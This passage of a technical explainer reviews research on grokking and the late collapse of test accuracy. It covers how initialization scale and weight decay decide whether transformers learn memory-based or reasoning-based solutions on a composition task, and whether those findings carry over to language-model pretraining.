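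The traps closely coincide with the decline. On MNIST without weight decay, neither hidden layer had any traps before or at the peak, but by the end the first had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With weight decay, the counts were two and one. In the modular addition transformer, none of the eight weight matrices had traps in the first two phases, but each had between three and seven in the late phase. In the GPT-2-style run, traps appeared at about the time the test loss reached its minimum.

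A second signal is less convincing. It is the exponent of a power law that the researchers fit to the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrices, and their theory gives an ideal value of 2. On MNIST, the average exponent was 2.9 at the accuracy peak and fell to 1.1 during the collapse. On modular addition, it was 2.0 in the grokked phase and rose to 3.9. The exponent would be hard to use on a new network because it can move in either direction and differed from its ideal value at one of the two peaks.

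In the modular addition run, the late network's outputs still follow the same frequencies as the grokked network's, and more strongly. In the embeddings, which represent the input numbers, three frequencies and their mirror images held about 89% of the variation in the grokked network but only about 12% in the late one. The generalizing circuit's rotation algorithm appears to be still there, with other large contributions interfering with it, although the paper describes the change as catastrophic forgetting. In ungrokking, by contrast, the generalizing circuit weakens relative to the memorizing one.

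On MNIST, the network seems to memorize differently in the late phase than it did before. At peak accuracy, the strongest input pattern in its first layer was a smooth ring. In the late phase, the strongest pattern looked like a handwritten 8, which the researchers interpret as a stored example or prototype.

It is less clear whether the traps cause the collapse. Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors and measured the change in test accuracy. Most replacements lowered accuracy further or made little difference, and some improved it slightly. The large weights apparently also contain something the network needs, because if the traps were only damage, replacing them should have restored much of the accuracy. The evidence is therefore stronger for traps being a warning sign than for their being the cause. Traps are also common in two large open-weight language models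 from OpenAI, but Prakash and Martin accept that this doesn't show harmful overfitting in those models.

The same two researchers wrote all three papers, and Martin also wrote the software that detects the traps. The decline in test accuracy is easy to measure without that software, so other groups could check it by continuing their own grokking runs for millions of steps, with and without weight decay.

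## When initialization and weight decay change the final solution

Initialization scale (α) and weight decay (λ) mostly affect when a network generalizes. On some tasks they also seem to affect what the network has learned by the end of training. This is easiest to see when two rules fit the training examples equally well and give different outputs only on unseen inputs.

### A held-out pair with two plausible answers

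Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, built a task of this kind for transformers. Each input is a list of nine numbers. The numbers 1 to 4 are "anchors" that stand for operations: 1 means add 5, 2 means add 1, 3 means subtract 2 and 4 means subtract 8. Every list has two anchors next to each other, and the network must apply both to the number just before them. If the list contains 23, 1, 2 in a row, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. The other numbers are noise.

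Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs. The researchers trained on correct answers for 14 of them. For the pair (3, 4) they deliberately taught a wrong rule, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and they left out (4, 3) altogether. After training, the network's answer to (4, 3) indicates what it has learned:

- **x − 10** means that it has learned what each anchor does and combines the two operations. This is the reasoning-based solution.
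- **x − 6** means that it gives (4, 3) the same answer as its mirror image (3, 4). This is the memory-based solution.

For x = 50, the first solution gives 40 and the second gives 44. Both do well on a normal test set with new numbers and familiar pairs, so that test set wouldn't distinguish them.

"Memory-based" is a slightly unfair name. The order of additions and subtractions doesn't matter, so all the other mirror-image pairs in the training data have matching answers. A network that ignores the order uses a real regularity, but it has to learn ten unordered pairs, while the other solution needs only four operations and one exception.

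### The phase diagram

Zhang and colleagues draw a layer's starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/d^γ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. They call γ the initialization rate. A larger γ means smaller weights, and γ = 0.5 is a common default. Relative to that default, the initialization scale is

α = d^(0.5 − γ)

Their single-head networks have width d = 400, so γ = 0.3 corresponds to α = 3.3 and γ = 0.7 to α = 0.30.

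They varied γ between these two values and the depth between two and six layers. Each network trained on 900,000 lists for 210 passes, with AdamW and λ = 0.01. With large initial weights, accuracy on (4, 3) was close to 100% if x − 6 counts as correct. With small initial weights, the networks tended to answer x − 10. Deep networks with the largest initial weights got less than 90% of new lists right, even for pairs they had trained on.

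A two-layer network learned the memory-based solution at the default initialization and the reasoning-based solution at γ = 0.8 (α of about 0.17). A multi-head GPT-2 model showed the same trend over a narrower range of γ. In Omnigrok's image tasks, by contrast, the standard initial weights were already small enough for the network to generalize.

The diagram probably makes the division look cleaner than it is, because for each random seed the team tried nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each answer separately. A setting where the answer depended on the learning rate could therefore score well on both answers.

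### How the two solutions work

Zhang and colleagues traced how information moves through two-layer networks of each type.

In the memory-based network, the first layer combines the two anchors at the last position in the list. The vectors for (3, 4) and (4, 3) are almost identical, so the network can't give them different answers. The second layer then brings in the number x, and the final feedforward layer looks up the result.

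In the reasoning-based network, the first layer copies x to the position of each anchor and combines it with that anchor's operation. The second layer brings the two results together. The resulting vectors depend mainly on the answer. For example, 36 with (3, 3) and 30 with (2, 2) both give 32, and their vectors are nearly parallel. In the memory-based network, inputs with the same answer have dissimilar vectors, so the last layer has to store many more cases.

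The weights also differ. In the reasoning-based network, the weight vectors of many neurons point in only a few directions, which the researchers call condensation. The embeddings of the numbers also line up in steps of 3 and 4. This arrangement suits the task because every difference between two of the four operations is a sum of 3s and 4s.

The proposed explanation is that a network with small weights adds complexity gradually and stops once it fits the data, while a network with large weights behaves much as it would in the lazy regime. The measurements show that simpler weights are correlated with the reasoning-based solution, but they don't show that the simplicity causes it.

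### A different solution or an unfinished run?

These experiments don't show whether the memory-based networks would have switched with more training. The main runs lasted about 92,000 steps. At the highest of the nine learning rates, 0.0003, and λ = 0.01, weight decay alone could shrink the weights by at most a quarter in that time. Going from γ = 0.5 to the scale of γ = 0.8 takes a sixfold reduction. At the team's usual learning rate, achieving this through decay alone would take roughly 15 times as many steps as the main runs.

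Their sweep of weight decay fits this reading. A three-layer network with γ = 0.5 gave the reasoning-based answer more often as λ rose from 0.003 to 0.3 and the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0006. If these runs were as long as the main ones, decay alone would shrink the weights by less than 1% at the lowest settings and about 3,000-fold at the highest. The sweep would then include both networks that keep their initial scale and networks that lose it completely.

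Still, more time might not help every network, because the slow drift towards smaller norms can stop at a local minimum. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters that got none of 40 held-out arithmetic problems right after 1.5 million training steps, although its accuracy was near 98% on familiar kinds of problem. This was a single run and didn't vary α or λ, so it shows only that memorization can last a very long time.

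### Complexity control

The same five researchers extended the work in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They treat initialization scale and weight decay as two ways to do what they call complexity control. The new version of the task removes the deliberately wrong rule and holds out both mirror-image pairs, so a network that combines the operations correctly gets both pairs right.

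In a GPT-2 model with ten layers and ten heads, trained with λ = 0.01, the team found three phases as γ increased. The values of γ below are the ones they used to illustrate each phase in a smaller two-layer network:

| Phase | Example γ | α for a layer with 400 inputs | New lists, familiar pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.0 | Poor | Poor |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Good | Poor |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.17 | Good | Good |

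In phase 2, networks with larger weights treat the two mirror-image pairs as unrelated, while those with smaller weights give both the same answer, though usually the wrong one. Raising λ moved networks through the phases in the same direction as shrinking the initial weights.

They measured the complexity of a weight matrix by its stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with ten equal singular values and the rest zero has a stable rank of 10, and one dominated by a single value has a stable rank near 1. The stable rank of the first layer's query matrices, which help determine where attention goes, fell from phase to phase.

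The best support for the explanation comes from a prediction about training speed. If networks with small weights learn common rules, exceptions should slow their training, while networks that memorize should be unaffected. The researchers gave more and more pairs answers that broke the rules. As the number of exceptions grew, networks with γ = 0.8 took longer to fit the data, while networks with γ = 0.5 took about the same time.

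### More realistic tasks

Zhang and colleagues also compared small initial weights and strong decay with large initial weights and weak decay on tasks closer to ordinary language:

- **SCAN** asks a network to turn commands into actions. "Turn left" appears only on its own in training, and the test puts it inside longer commands.
- **COGS** asks for the meaning of sentences. With 20,000 training examples, both networks scored over 99% on familiar kinds of sentence, but the one with small weights and strong decay did clearly better on new kinds.
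- **PrOntoQA** asks whether a chain of reasoning is correct. A network with γ = 0.7 and λ = 0.1 fitted the data faster and generalized better than one with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01.

In these three comparisons, the researchers changed both settings at once, so we can't tell which one helped. Two other tests varied only the initialization. In the first, an image generator was trained on four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size. With default initial weights it drew a triangle when asked for a small red circle, and with smaller initial weights it drew a circle. In the second, GPT-2 Medium models trained on 40 billion tokens of computer code, or of code and Wikipedia, predicted text better when they started with smaller weights. The advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens on code alone and after about 30 billion with Wikipedia included.

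The researchers warn that pushing a network towards reasoning may weaken its memory for specific facts, and they suggest adding a retrieval system to compensate. They analyzed internal mechanisms only in small models and on synthetic data.

### Language models see most text once

There is good reason to doubt that any of this applies to large language models. They typically make about one pass through their training data, while grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times. Nearly all the text in each training step is new to the model, so its training loss is close to its test loss, and there is little gap for weight decay to close.

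*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) concludes that weight decay in this setting lowers the training loss by changing the effective learning rate, rather than acting as a regularizer. Weight decay also keeps training stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory.

They illustrate the difference with an image classifier trained for either 500 passes through 10,000 images or one pass through 5 million, which is the same amount of training. Weight decay reduced the test error in both cases. With 500 passes, it did so even though the network still fitted its training images perfectly. With one pass, the network performed equally well on training and test images, and decay seemed to make training faster. In further many-pass experiments, networks with the same final weight norm and training loss had different test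 errors, depending on their initial learning rate.

The number of passes over the training data also matters for language models. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained ordinary language models with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens for 96 passes. Removing weight decay severely worsened their validation loss and benchmark scores. Models that reuse a limited dataset are therefore closer to the conditions of grokking experiments, although this result doesn't show delayed generalization.

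### Weight decay sweeps in pretraining

Weight decay can still affect what a language model is able to do. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned each on twelve tasks. They wanted to know how well a model learns new things after pretraining, which they call plasticity. The usual λ in pretraining is 0.1. Of the values they tried, these worked best:

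| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In most rows, the model that predicted text best was not the one that learned best from fine-tuning. Models with similar pretraining losses can evidently differ in ways that only show up later, and the composition task was built to expose such differences. But Han and colleagues measured how well a model learns with further training, not whether it had reached a different solution to the same problem. They found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting and made representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, and they offer both as possible explanations for the fine-tuning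 results.

### Initialization scale in pretraining

The most direct test of both settings comes from Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*. Their team includes all five researchers from the composition studies, so this isn't an independent replication. They pretrained 15 models with 180 million parameters on 40 billion tokens each, and report these average benchmark scores:

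| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| λ = 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| λ = 1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Weight decay matters much more than initialization here. Raising γ from 0.1 to 1 makes the initial weights of a layer with 1,280 inputs more than 600 times smaller, but at λ = 1 this hardly changed the score. The models also ended with similar weight norms at λ = 1, whatever their γ, so strong decay seems to have removed the effect of the starting scale. At λ = 0.1, smaller initial weights helped a little.

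Hang and colleagues then compared larger models, with 0.9 billion parameters. Changing (γ, λ) from (0.5, 0.1) to (1, 1) raised the average score after fine-tuning by 4.6 points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 21.8 to 40.2. Before fine-tuning, the average gain was less than one point, and the GSM8K score rose only from 1.9 to 2.4. Hang and colleagues suggest that poor training data explains these small gains. Another possible explanation, based on Han and colleagues' finding, is that strong decay makes a model easier to fine-tune.

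With 2.4 billion parameters, the gain was 3.4 points after fine-tuning and about 3 before it. Training at γ = 1 was unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss, so the team used γ = 0.58. For a layer with 3,200 inputs, this makes the initial weights about half as large as at γ = 0.5, while λ is ten times as large, so the comparison is almost entirely about weight decay. The unstable model with γ = 1 scored almost the same on average, 50.4 against 50.9, which again suggests that γ matters little once λ = 1.

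Hang and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning, but the benchmarks can't establish this. They have no equivalent of the pair (4, 3), where the answer shows whether a model combined known operations or copied a stored result. A higher effective learning rate could also produce better scores, and Hang and colleagues don't test for that.

They also report that the loss falls faster as models and datasets grow when γ is fixed across model sizes than when the standard deviation is fixed at 0.02, a common default. These runs used at most 1.4 billion tokens, which is far less than normal pretraining and fewer than two per parameter for the largest model. In that model, a layer with 1,920 inputs starts with nearly the same standard deviation either way (0.023 with γ = 0.5), so the difference must come from other layers or from chance.

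### Delayed generalization in a 7-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model trained for about one pass over its data. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on related benchmark questions jumps later. This delay was longer for harder material. They found no moment when the whole model suddenly generalized.

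This is weaker evidence for grokking than it first appears. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stable, which they acknowledge can happen before the model has seen the text. They also group the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the answers became reliably correct, so the grouping itself partly produces a jump in accuracy at that point. Answering a maths question may also take more skill than predicting the next word of a maths text, which would delay the rise in accuracy even if the model never switched from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one.

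OLMoE's checkpoints come from one training run, with one set of starting weights and one decay schedule. To show that α or λ controls these lags, one would have to pretrain the same model several times with different values and check whether the jumps happen at different times.
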